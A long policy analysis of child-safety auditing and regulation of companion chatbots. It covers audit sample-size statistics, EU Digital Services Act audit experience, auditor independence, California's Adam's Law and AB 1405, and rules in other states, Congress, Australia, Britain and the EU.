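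The results apply only to the version the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks", and they recommend that findings expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. After each update, the auditor could rerun a fixed set of conversations to detect changes and add some new ones in case the company had tuned the model to the old set. A new model would need much more retesting than a small change to a filter.

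### How many conversations are enough

Suppose the auditor reviews 300 representative conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, each conversation has a 1 − *p* chance of being free of failures, and the chance that all *n* of them are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the auditor sets this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

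Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If a test of 300 conversations finds no failures, the upper limit on the chatbot's failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The chatbot may be much safer than that, but the test can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million conversations. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

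| Conversations with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The 95% figure means that if the true rate were above the limit, a run this long without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the chatbot is safe. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the auditor would need roughly 47,000 conversations to rule out the same rate of one in 10,000.

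Samples this large are needed only for a chatbot that is already fairly safe. If a chatbot fails in a quarter of conversations, a random sample of 300 will estimate that rate to within about five percentage points, which is enough to show that the chatbot needs work.

The rule also assumes that the auditor draws the conversations at random from the kind of use the claim covers, because an auditor can't learn how a model handles role-play from 300 homework questions. The model must stay the same throughout the test, and the grader must catch every failure. If the grader misses one in five, the 1% limit rises to 1.25%.

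The conversations must also be independent of one another. Suppose the 300 conversations come from ten scripted children, each having 30 nearly identical chats. If the chatbot treats each child the same way every time, the auditor has only ten observations, and the failure rate across children could be as high as 26%. Rerunning a script is easy, but it adds much less information than writing a new one.

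Auditors should sample crisis conversations separately because they are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a child in crisis (an invented figure), a random sample of 30,000 will contain only about 30 of them. Even if the chatbot handles all 30 well, it could still be failing in nearly 10% of crises. The separate sample should contain perhaps 3,000 crisis conversations. The company's classifier can find most of them, but it will miss some in which a child only hints at what is wrong, so the auditor also needs to search a random sample of the conversations the classifier did not flag.

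A low failure rate per conversation can still mean a high risk for a child who uses the chatbot every day. At a failure rate of 1%, a child who has 100 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one failure, if each conversation carries the same independent risk. But failures are probably concentrated among the children who raise the most difficult subjects.

Computers make large tests practical. *SAFE-Teen* ran more than 30,000 simulated conversations, although that was only about 900 for each chatbot in each condition, with and without the safety prompt. Checking the grades is likely to be harder than running the conversations, since clinicians can't read 30,000 transcripts.

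### Lessons from European platform audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides the best evidence on how compulsory audits of online platforms work. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. For each legal duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the overall opinion is positive, the auditor must also recommend improvements, according to the DSA article reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform must then correct the faults and report on what it did, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025).

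Companies published the first two rounds of reports in late 2024 and late 2025. The reports covered social networks, online shops, search engines and similar services, so they provide more evidence about auditing than about chatbots.

The DSA bans advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, so an auditor has to consider how the platform identifies them. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared how auditors did this in the first round of audits. YouTube's auditor, EY, wrote that it had validated the sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate. When EY audited Facebook and Instagram for Meta, it took reasonable certainty to mean the age the user had stated. A child who had entered an adult's birth date would therefore have counted as an adult in the audit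 as well as on the platform.

Some auditors gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors. Holznagel found that EY withheld its opinion on this and 13 other provisions for Facebook because the European Commission was already investigating the company. KPMG did the same for TikTok on several provisions. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. That is a reason for caution, but it left parents without an independent opinion on the duties that already worried a regulator.

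Companies pay for their own audits, yet 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion in the second round, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in the audit system's reputation. The analysis shows that auditors were harshest about the specific duty to tell people promptly about decisions on content they had reported and how to challenge them, on which 43% of reports were negative. On the open-ended duties to assess and reduce risks, auditors mostly made comments, or gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating.

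These results may reflect how the auditors worked, although platforms may simply be better at assessing risks than at sending notices. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the law's wording as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had them. Under its contract, EY would not give "opinions of legal interpretation". Holznagel objects that an auditor who won't interpret the law ends up checking whether a company meets its own reading of the law. A rule that a chatbot must not encourage "emotional dependence" would raise the same problem, because the company could decide what counts as dependence.

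A regulator could prevent this by specifying the test, including the ages to simulate, the grading guide and the highest acceptable failure rate. Solarova and colleagues warn that overly rigid standards may not suit every platform or keep up with new technology. Companies might also train their chatbots to pass a known test. Publishing the criteria but keeping the test conversations secret would reduce that risk.

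Auditors also checked documents more than behaviour. They used an international assurance standard whose methods, such as inspecting records and interviewing managers, come from financial auditing. These methods work well if a control that operates today will still operate tomorrow, which is a poor assumption for software that learns from new data. EY examined YouTube's recommendation software but gave no opinion on its "design, operation, and monitoring".

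An auditor's openness about gaps in its evidence may have counted against the platform it audited. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it said it could not gather enough evidence, while YouTube's auditor gave positive conclusions on claims backed by no published figures. If this pattern continues, companies will prefer auditors who don't discuss the limits of their work. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and record what the platform shows those users. Auditors can test results directly, as they mostly did at Booking.com in the second round.

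### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Platforms choose and pay their own auditors under the DSA. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. X hired FTI Consulting, the only auditor to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risks. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on those duties, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions on duties under investigation.

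A company that can dismiss a critical auditor gives the next one a reason to be lenient. Changing auditors can still be healthy, and some European rules on financial audits require it. X may also have been a worse platform than the others, which would explain some of FTI's criticism. X's refusal also shows that a negative opinion can have little effect when a company is allowed to explain its inaction instead of fixing the fault.

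Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and that standard contracts discourage companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

The *SAFE KIDS Act* would go further by excluding any auditor that had received money from a chatbot provider in the past three years. The auditor would also have to certify that it would receive no money from a provider during the audit. Yet the bill would make providers pay for an audit every year. Read literally, it would bar an auditor paid directly by one provider from auditing any provider for the next three years, and there may not be enough qualified firms to do annual audits under that rule. A fund that collected fees from providers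 and paid auditors might solve this problem, but the bill doesn't create one.

Britain's Online Safety Act offers a more practical model. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes how the regulator, Ofcom, can obtain a report from a "skilled person" to help it investigate a company or understand its risks. Ofcom can choose the expert and have the company pay. The expert then has much less reason to please the company, though perhaps more reason to please Ofcom.

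### Confidential reports and old findings

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of an audit secret. Details of a filter could help people evade it, and case records could identify children. Publishing a failure rate carries neither risk, so a public summary should at least give the number of conversations tested, the failures by type and user age, the version of the model and the auditor's financial ties.

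The *SAFE KIDS Act* would keep the full report confidential but send it to the FTC, which would publish a high-level summary in a public register. Under Adam's Law (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026), the public also gets only a high-level summary. If a summary only describes an operator's policies and concludes that the operator generally followed them, a parent will learn little more from it than from the operator's own website.

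Platforms must publish their DSA audit reports, with some redactions, but Albert notes that researchers have consistently struggled to work out which methods and evidence the auditors used.

Even a clear report may describe a product that has since changed. Google's second DSA audit covered the year from 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2025. EY finished its reports on 27 August 2025, and that round of reports became public in late November. By then, a fault from the first month of that period would have been about 17 months old, and a chatbot company could have replaced its model several times.

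Annual audits alone are not enough. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, suggested auditing California's chatbot operators even less often, every two years, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A two-year cycle could work for things that change slowly, such as staffing and complaint handling, if the auditor also retested the chatbot after every major update.

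### Standards, benchmarks and auditors in 2026

Auditors can use several standards, but few would let them pass or fail a chatbot on its behaviour towards children. IEEE 2089, an engineering standard from 2021, covers age-appropriate digital services, and ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers how organisations manage AI. Both mainly describe processes a company should follow, and neither sets a limit on how often a chatbot may mishandle a conversation with a child in crisis.

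Rules written for advanced AI can also miss the harms that worry parents. Brundage and colleagues compared company policies and laws on four groups of risks, one of which includes emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm. The policies of companies such as OpenAI, Meta and xAI covered that group only partly, and two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, did not cover it. A company could therefore pass an audit against either law without anyone checking whether its chatbot encourages self-harm or emotional dependence in children.

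Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests with a scoring guide, are more developed. An auditor could borrow from *SAFE-Teen* or korabench, but would still need private test conversations and a limit on how many failures to allow. Setting that limit means judging how much risk to children is acceptable, so a public authority should do it rather than the auditor or the company.

No single profession has all the skills an audit needs. Accountants know how to handle evidence and confidential records, AI evaluators know how to test models, and clinicians can recognise a poor response to a child in distress. Specialist bodies such as the Age Check Certification Scheme can assess age assurance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such organisations work as a consortium, and call for an accreditation scheme for auditors of advanced AI. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* would have set independence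 and ability as the criteria for auditors, without requiring a particular licence. That is sensible while the field is so new, but it would have left the state's attorney general to keep out weak auditors.

Many small companion apps rent their language model from a larger company, which creates another difficulty for auditors. An auditor can test how such an app responds, but may have no access to the model's developer and no warning when the model changes. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of an app is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model behind it.

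It is unclear whether any chatbot company has published an independent child-safety audit with all five elements. Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens was public and detailed, but the testers had only the access of ordinary users. The American Psychological Association reviewed a draft of OpenAI's principles for teenagers, which is different from checking whether ChatGPT follows them.

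METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provided the closest precedent for a child-safety audit when it reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of whether its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest level they define. A similar review of a company's child-safety evidence would be a modest start, because at that level the auditor still takes much of what the company says on trust.

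## Mandated standards: California's law and other rules

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, required operators to make a few disclosures and relied mostly on lawsuits to check compliance. Adam's Law adds detailed duties towards children and requires independent audits of whether operators meet them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two laws less than a year apart. In that time, he also vetoed a stricter bill, and OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped a ballot measure on the same subject.

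### A modest law and a stricter bill

On 13 October 2025, Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The veto came "after weeks of lobbying", according to Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots*.

SB 243 requires operators to take particular steps, such as reminding children that they are talking to a machine. AB 1064 would instead have judged a chatbot by what it was foreseeably capable of, including encouraging self-harm and engaging in violent or sexually explicit exchanges.

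Newsom's worry that the bill might amount to a total ban was plausible. Because a language model can produce almost any sentence, the bill's reach would have depended heavily on how courts read the word "foreseeably". Bauer-Kahan replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that the bill "targeted the most harmful characteristics of chatbots" and would still have allowed educational tools. Newsom promised to work on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

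### The ballot measure

OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, proposed rival ballot measures, then combined them in January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Critics argued that the backers should go through the legislature instead, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

California legislators can hold hearings on a bill and amend it as they learn more, but they generally can't amend a measure that voters have passed unless the measure allows it or voters approve the change. That is a serious drawback for rules about a technology that changes every few months.

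Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the ballot measure effort, but much of its content survived. The committee describes SB 1119, by Senator Steve Padilla, and a parallel Assembly bill as attempts to build on the measure's framework. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks eventually agreed to back SB 1119 and named it after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI.

### What operators must do from July 2027

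Newsom signed SB 1119 (Chapter 190, Statutes of 2026) on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties towards children begin on 1 July.

The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and gives no later date for the deletion, so they appear to lapse on 1 January. From then until July, neither statute would require an operator to remind a 14-year-old to take a break, and a reminder that was compulsory throughout 2026 would become voluntary again. SB 243's suicide and self-harm protocol, which covers users of every age, stays in force.

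An operator must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. For apps, it determines age mainly through the signal that AB 1043 requires devices to send. An operator that excludes minors must also publish a description of how it determines age, according to *Adam's Law*, an analysis of the statute for the law firm ZwillGen (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The remaining duties fall on operators that let children in.

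Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, such an operator must write an assessment of the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must describe how the operator tested for each of these and which outside experts the operator consulted on new methods. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice.

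The assessment requirement has two weaknesses. First, psychological harm counts only if it would be severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child", but the children most at risk from a chatbot may be unusually lonely or already ill. Second, the duty arises only on a release or a substantial modification, so an operator that leaves an old chatbot running unchanged after July 2027 does not seem to need an assessment. Large companies update their models too often for this to matter much, but a neglected small app could go unassessed for years.

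The operator also needs a protocol for crises, including a clear referral to a hotline or similar service. If it determines that a child poses a "credible and imminent" risk of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or both. CalMatters reported at the signing that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detected such a threat, but the law lets an operator choose the crisis line instead. That choice is defensible, since an alert could put some children in danger at home, but it means the law doesn't guarantee a warning to parents who have linked their accounts.

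Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Families who suspect that a chatbot contributed to the harm would no longer depend on the company's goodwill to preserve the evidence.

All of this depends on the operator noticing that a user may be at risk. A chatbot that mistakes an indirect sign of suicide risk for an ordinary bad mood will not trigger the crisis duty. *SAFE-Teen*, the study of 18 chatbots, found that they missed such signs about as often with safety instructions as without them.

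### Time limits, memory and forbidden replies

By default, push notifications are off, and a child may spend no more than an hour per session and two hours a day chatting with an operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and parents must also be able to block a child under 16 entirely. Because the daily limit applies to each operator separately, a child could spend two hours on one company's app and then two on another's.

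A chatbot may not carry a child's past conversations into new ones unless a parent allows it, although it may remember what it needs to keep the child safe or apply the child's preferences. For 16- and 17-year-olds, an operator may turn this memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop its safety measures from weakening as a result. Those controls can include preventing the chatbot from returning to subjects the operator has identified as risky.

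Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children. Some concern content, such as encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or drug use, and producing sexual material. The rest concern the chatbot's relationship with the child. It should not express romantic interest, claim to have feelings, flatter the child excessively, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discourage the child from taking breaks. It also should not ask for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, or help the child hide their use from a parent.

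Adam's Law differs from AB 1064 in that a single bad reply would not by itself put an operator in breach if the operator had taken reasonable measures to prevent such replies. That makes the rule workable but leaves much for a court to decide. An engineer and a child psychologist will interpret "excessive praise" differently, for example, and a lot of praise may be appropriate for a 13-year-old who has just finished a first short story.

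From July, the law also bars operators from selling personal information gathered from a child through a companion chatbot, or using a child's chats to target advertising. Character.AI expects its bankruptcy sale to close around the end of 2026, before these limits take effect.

The law's duties will apply to whoever runs Character.AI after a sale, but the law would not require the buyer to keep the ban on open-ended chat. A new owner could let 15-year-olds use open-ended chat again for up to two hours a day, or longer with a parent's permission, as long as it met the other duties. Character.AI set the same daily limit for minors in October 2025 as a temporary step towards the ban.

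Anyone must be able to report an incident to the operator, and the state's attorney general must open a public channel for complaints by 1 January 2028.

### What changed over the summer

The committee's 1 July 2026 analysis describes a version of the bill that differs from the final law in many details, so figures taken from it are often wrong.

| | Version of 25 June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
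| Frequency of audits | Every year | Every two years |
| Start of audits | 180 days after the attorney general adopts rules | 1 January 2029 for existing chatbots; 2032 for smaller companies |
| Audit reports | Full report to the attorney general | Summary to the attorney general; full report on request, for cause |
| Researchers | Access to anonymised audit data | No access |
| Parental alerts | Within 12 hours, for a substantial risk of any covered harm | As soon as practicable, for an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, unless the operator offers a direct crisis line |
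| Memory | Conversations deleted within 48 hours unless a parent consents | Off by default, with an exception for ages 16 and 17 |
| Push notifications | Off during specified hours | Off by default at all hours |
| Punitive damages | Yes | Not listed |
| Civil penalties, per child and violation | Up to $5,000 if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | The same |

Most of the changes favour operators, though the rule on notifications became stricter. In mid-August legislators added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, but they removed it in the last round of amendments, days before the final vote. Its removal is a loss because the products keep changing, and the duty would have covered harms that legislators had not anticipated.

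### Penalties and the right to sue

Public prosecutors can seek the civil penalties in the table, and the attorney general can also ask a court to order an operator to change its conduct. A child, or a parent on the child's behalf, has a narrower right to sue, limited to actual harm resulting from a breach of the rules on crises, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and forbidden behaviour. This right doesn't cover a missing risk assessment, a missing audit or the misuse of the child's data.

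Financial harm must also exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. If a companion app persuades a 14-year-old to spend $600 on virtual gifts to keep a character happy, that may well break the law, but only a prosecutor could act on it under this statute.

Families had a stronger right in 2026 in one respect, because SB 243 lets a person injured by a breach recover at least $1,000 per violation, even if they can prove only a smaller loss. That minimum will no longer apply to the duties towards known minors once those duties leave SB 243. But Adam's Law preserves claims under other laws, so parents can still sue for negligence or a defective product, as the Raines did.

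### The audit clause

The chaptered text contains two versions of the audit clause, which explains some of the confusion about it. The first was to apply if AB 1405, a companion bill on auditors, failed, and the second if it passed. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed AB 1405 the day before he signed Adam's Law, together with SB 813, a law on how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state rules. The second version therefore applies.

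According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may check an AI system's compliance with state law. To register, auditors must supply information such as their qualifications, the standards they apply and their working procedures. No one tests their competence, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse any auditor listed.

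Registered auditors must follow rules on independence. They may not audit their own work or have financial or business ties that would be expected to impair their judgement. Anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months can't take part. An individual may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but may as soon as it ends. An earlier version of the bill imposed a 12-month wait. Accounting firms can follow their own profession's rules instead. The company being audited still chooses and pays the auditor.

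An operator whose chatbot is already on the market must have its first audit by 1 January 2029. One that launches its first chatbot after that date must have an audit before the launch. Operators must then have an audit every two years, and an extra one before any substantial modification that their own risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children.

The agency will begin issuing auditor registration numbers on 1 January 2029, the last day for the first audits, so unregistered auditors will carry out nearly all of those audits. The detailed rules on independence bind only registered auditors. Adam's Law defines the audit as the work of an "independent third-party auditor", but the version of the clause that explained this term will never apply. An operator could use a sympathetic auditor to meet the first deadline unless the agency or the legislature fixes the timing.

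**Who is exempt.** Until 2032, the audit requirement does not apply to operators with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI, Meta and Google are far above that threshold. Character.AI, whose conduct did most to start this debate, had annualized revenue of about $64 million in its best month. It will therefore be exempt for another five years unless its new owner has other large sources of revenue. Small apps such as HereHaven and Seewa AI will also be exempt. Adam's Law still imposes its other duties on these companies, but does not require an outsider to check their compliance.

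The auditor is entitled to "all documentation reasonably necessary" and must report whether the operator has adopted and followed policies to comply with the law. The report covers the operator's safeguards and the tests of whether they work. The clause does not entitle the auditor to run its own conversations with the chatbot or to sample real ones, and it sets no limit on how often the chatbot may fail. An auditor could ask for more access, and AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to disclose any material gap in what it could examine.

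The operator gets the auditor's full report. Within 30 business days it must send the attorney general a summary of the findings, and within 90 days it must post a high-level summary on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause, and the operator may redact trade secrets and private information if it explains why. The report then stays confidential, though prosecutors in the attorney general's office can use it to enforce the law.

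Both common accounts of the clause are partly right. Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, a release from the three authors, describes "findings submitted to the California Attorney General". That is accurate for a summary, but the operator writes it. A responsible company officer must confirm its accuracy, though not under penalty of perjury. The unused version of the clause would also have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

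If a large operator received its first report on 1 December 2028, the attorney general would have the summary by mid-January 2029 and parents could read the website version by 1 March, more than four years after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. The law would not automatically require the operator to act on a damning report. The attorney general would first have to suspect a problem from the company's own summary, a complaint or an outside test, and then ask for the rest of the report.

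### Who shaped the final text

The least flattering account of OpenAI's role is that it opposed the tougher bill in 2025, helped write the framework for its replacement, and endorsed the replacement once legislators had softened it. The timing of events in August 2026 encouraged this suspicion. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI's chief executive tried to speak to the governor in the week before the vote. That Friday, 28 August, legislators amended the bill, narrowing the situations in which families could sue, and it passed the following Monday.

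A person familiar with the matter denied that Altman and Newsom spoke directly that week, and Gizmodo said any effect on the amendments was unclear. OpenAI would not comment on the record about the approach.

In a letter to Newsom on the day of the amendments, OpenAI wrote that the bill built on safety measures the company had "long supported", both in its products and through the ballot measure, and that it would keep AI available to teenagers for learning. The letter doesn't mention AB 1064 or the right to sue. OpenAI had not resisted every rule in 2025, however. It praised Newsom for signing SB 243, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*, an Associated Press story.

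In the bill authors' release, Wicks said they had "negotiated for months with stakeholders to get this right" and "held the line on the essential safeguards". The release cites votes of 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. But the committee's analysis shows that the Senate vote took place before July, so it reflects support for an earlier and generally stricter version.

Industry pressure very probably weakened the bill, but it is much harder to trace a particular change to OpenAI. Fewer lawsuits and no punitive damages would help any operator, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce was also asking for amendments. The $500 million threshold addresses a complaint by the American Innovators Network that the bill would cost startups too much. It does not help OpenAI, which still has to pay for audits that its smaller competitors can skip.

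The final law matches OpenAI's wishes most clearly on memory. In its letter, OpenAI calls memory "integral" to a safe product for teenagers, because ChatGPT can use it to recognise a worrying pattern over time, and credits legislators with preserving responsible uses of it. The June version would have required children's chats to be deleted within two days unless a parent agreed to keep them. But OpenAI got only part of what it wanted, since the exception for memory by default starts at 16 and ChatGPT for Teens starts at 13. The safety argument is also weaker than the letter suggests, because the final law lets a chatbot keep information necessary for a child's safety at any age.

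OpenAI may not be finished. The letter looks forward to "opportunities to improve key provisions" as the law takes effect.

### Other states and Congress

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, resembles SB 243. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. These duties cover all users, so an operator doesn't have to work out who is a child. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for a breach, but the law does not provide for audits.

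Colorado passed a chatbot law in 2026 that requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy both Colorado's rules and California's, which should make complying with age-estimation requirements cheaper than critics of a state-by-state patchwork fear.

Several bills in Congress would set a national rule. The GUARD Act goes furthest. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in the week of Character.AI's announcement. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require operators to verify ages and create criminal penalties for some chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0. If it became law in that form, a buyer of Character.AI could no longer reverse the company's ban on its own.

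By contrast, the SAFE KIDS Act relies on inspection. It would require annual audits and send every full report to the Federal Trade Commission, making its checks stricter than those in California's law. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, nor had the CHATBOT Act, another Senate proposal. A unanimous committee vote shows broad support, but it doesn't guarantee a bill time on the Senate floor or a majority in the House.

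### Australia, Britain and the European Union

Regulators abroad have more power to question companies than the state laws give any American agency. They rely more on general online-safety law than on rules written for companion chatbots.

Under Australia's system of co-regulation, industry associations drafted the codes that now cover AI companions, and the regulator, eSafety, registered them and can enforce them. The codes require age assurance for companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material. eSafety can also make a company answer questions before anyone has proved a breach, as it did with its notices to Character.AI and its rivals. California's attorney general, by contrast, must have cause to see an audit report.

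Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to assess risks to children and protect them from harmful content. Ofcom writes the codes of practice and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Parliament passed the Act in 2023 with social media and search engines in mind. It covers sites where users share chatbots they have made, but does not always cover private conversations with a company's own chatbot. The government said in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. Those duties would not cover a chatbot that is merely manipulative, because much of what makes a companion chatbot risky for a child is legal.

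The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A companion chatbot that makes a lonely child feel guilty for leaving might violate this ban, but a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the actual or likely harm. Since August 2026 the Act has also required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Digital Services Act requires yearly audits only for very large platforms and search engines, which excludes most companion apps.

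| Regime | Who sets the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Adam's Law | Legislature | The operator; outside auditors for the largest companies | Civil penalties, court orders, some family lawsuits | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 |
| New York | Legislature | Attorney general, after a complaint or investigation | Up to $15,000 a day | In force |
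| Australia | Industry, with the regulator's approval | eSafety | Up to A$49.5 million for defying a direction to comply | In force |
| United Kingdom | Parliament and Ofcom | Ofcom, with outside experts if it wishes | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue | In force, with gaps for some chatbots |
| European Union, AI Act | EU legislators | Mainly national authorities | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices | In force in stages |

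California has the most specific rules on how a chatbot may behave towards a child, but it is weaker on checking whether companies follow them. Australian officials can already demand answers from a small company, whereas Californian officials will mostly wait for complaints, or until 2029 for summaries from the largest operators.

### Threats from Washington and the courts

Congress could override some or all of the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported. Adam's Law might survive because it mainly governs how companies offer a finished product to children. However,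 its requirements for risk assessments and audits come closer to regulating development.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the White House had offered to support federal online-safety laws, including the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification, if Congress blocked state AI laws. By September, Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

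None of these proposals had passed by early December. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to prepare legislation that would override state AI rules but not child-safety protections. Such an exception would probably save Adam's Law, but companies could still dispute whether a given duty, such as auditing, counts as child safety.

Court challenges may be a more immediate threat to Adam's Law. Google, Meta and TikTok have already challenged AB 1709, a California law from the same package, which limits personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) summarises their argument that it overrides editorial discretion and parental choice. An operator could make a similar argument against a law that bars its chatbot from flattering a child or expressing affection. California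 would have a better answer on parental choice, since parents can change the time limits and memory settings in Adam's Law. The restrictions on what a chatbot may say seem more vulnerable because they depend on the content of its replies. If a court struck some of them down, the law's severability clause should keep the time limits, crisis duties and audits in force.

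## The case for company-led safety backed by lawsuits

The best argument against detailed mandates is that chatbot companies should design the safeguards and courts should make careless companies pay damages. Opponents of mandates can argue this without claiming that the companies deserve trust. The argument has three premises. First, a company understands its own chatbot and can change it within days, while a legislature may take a year or more. Second, bad publicity and the prospect of damages give the company a reason to use what it knows. Third, detailed mandates harm start-ups, free speech and teenagers in ways that a lawsuit against one careless company does not.

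Few people defend all three premises together, though ITIF comes closest. It wants companies to develop shared standards on subjects such as emotional dependence and self-harm, building on measures like OpenAI's age prediction, but it also supports a few legal duties, including crisis referrals. The trade groups that opposed the bill behind Adam's Law share ITIF's worries about mandates, but they also wanted to limit lawsuits, which are the main way this approach would hold companies accountable.

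### Knowledge and speed

The record supports the claim about speed. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Most of the duties in the law named after their son begin in July 2027, almost two years after the lawsuit.

Companies can also tailor safeguards to particular products. Snap blocked drug-related keywords in its chatbot, My AI, and xAI put a PIN on the settings of Grok's Kids Mode so that children could not turn off its filters, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A law requiring every company to adopt either measure would suit some chatbots badly. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to the bill's time limits on similar grounds, arguing that a universal limit overrides the operator's own risk assessment and treats a 17-year-old's homework assistant like an app built for companionship.

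But a company can know about a fault and tolerate it, as OpenAI and Meta did. OpenAI did not tell the public that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations until after the Raines had sued. Meta's legal and policy staff approved guidelines that let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children.

Defenders of company-led safety can reply that these companies needed a stronger incentive, and that a legislature could provide one without designing a chatbot. This is fair, but the whole argument then depends on whether publicity and lawsuits are a strong enough incentive.

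### Reputation and the threat of damages

Reputation matters most to a company whose customers can compare products and leave. A school choosing an AI assistant may well avoid one with a bad record on self-harm, but a 15-year-old looking for a replacement for Character.AI probably won't, and many parents don't know which apps their children use. The smallest companion apps have little reputation to lose. Much of the pressure on companies to protect children therefore has to come from lawsuits.

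In theory, liability encourages companies to take care without any official having to understand chatbots, because a company will pay for a safeguard that costs less than the damages it expects to avoid. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $200 million judgment from 10% to 5%. A company rich enough to pay the judgment would avoid an expected $10 million in damages, so the safeguard is worth buying.

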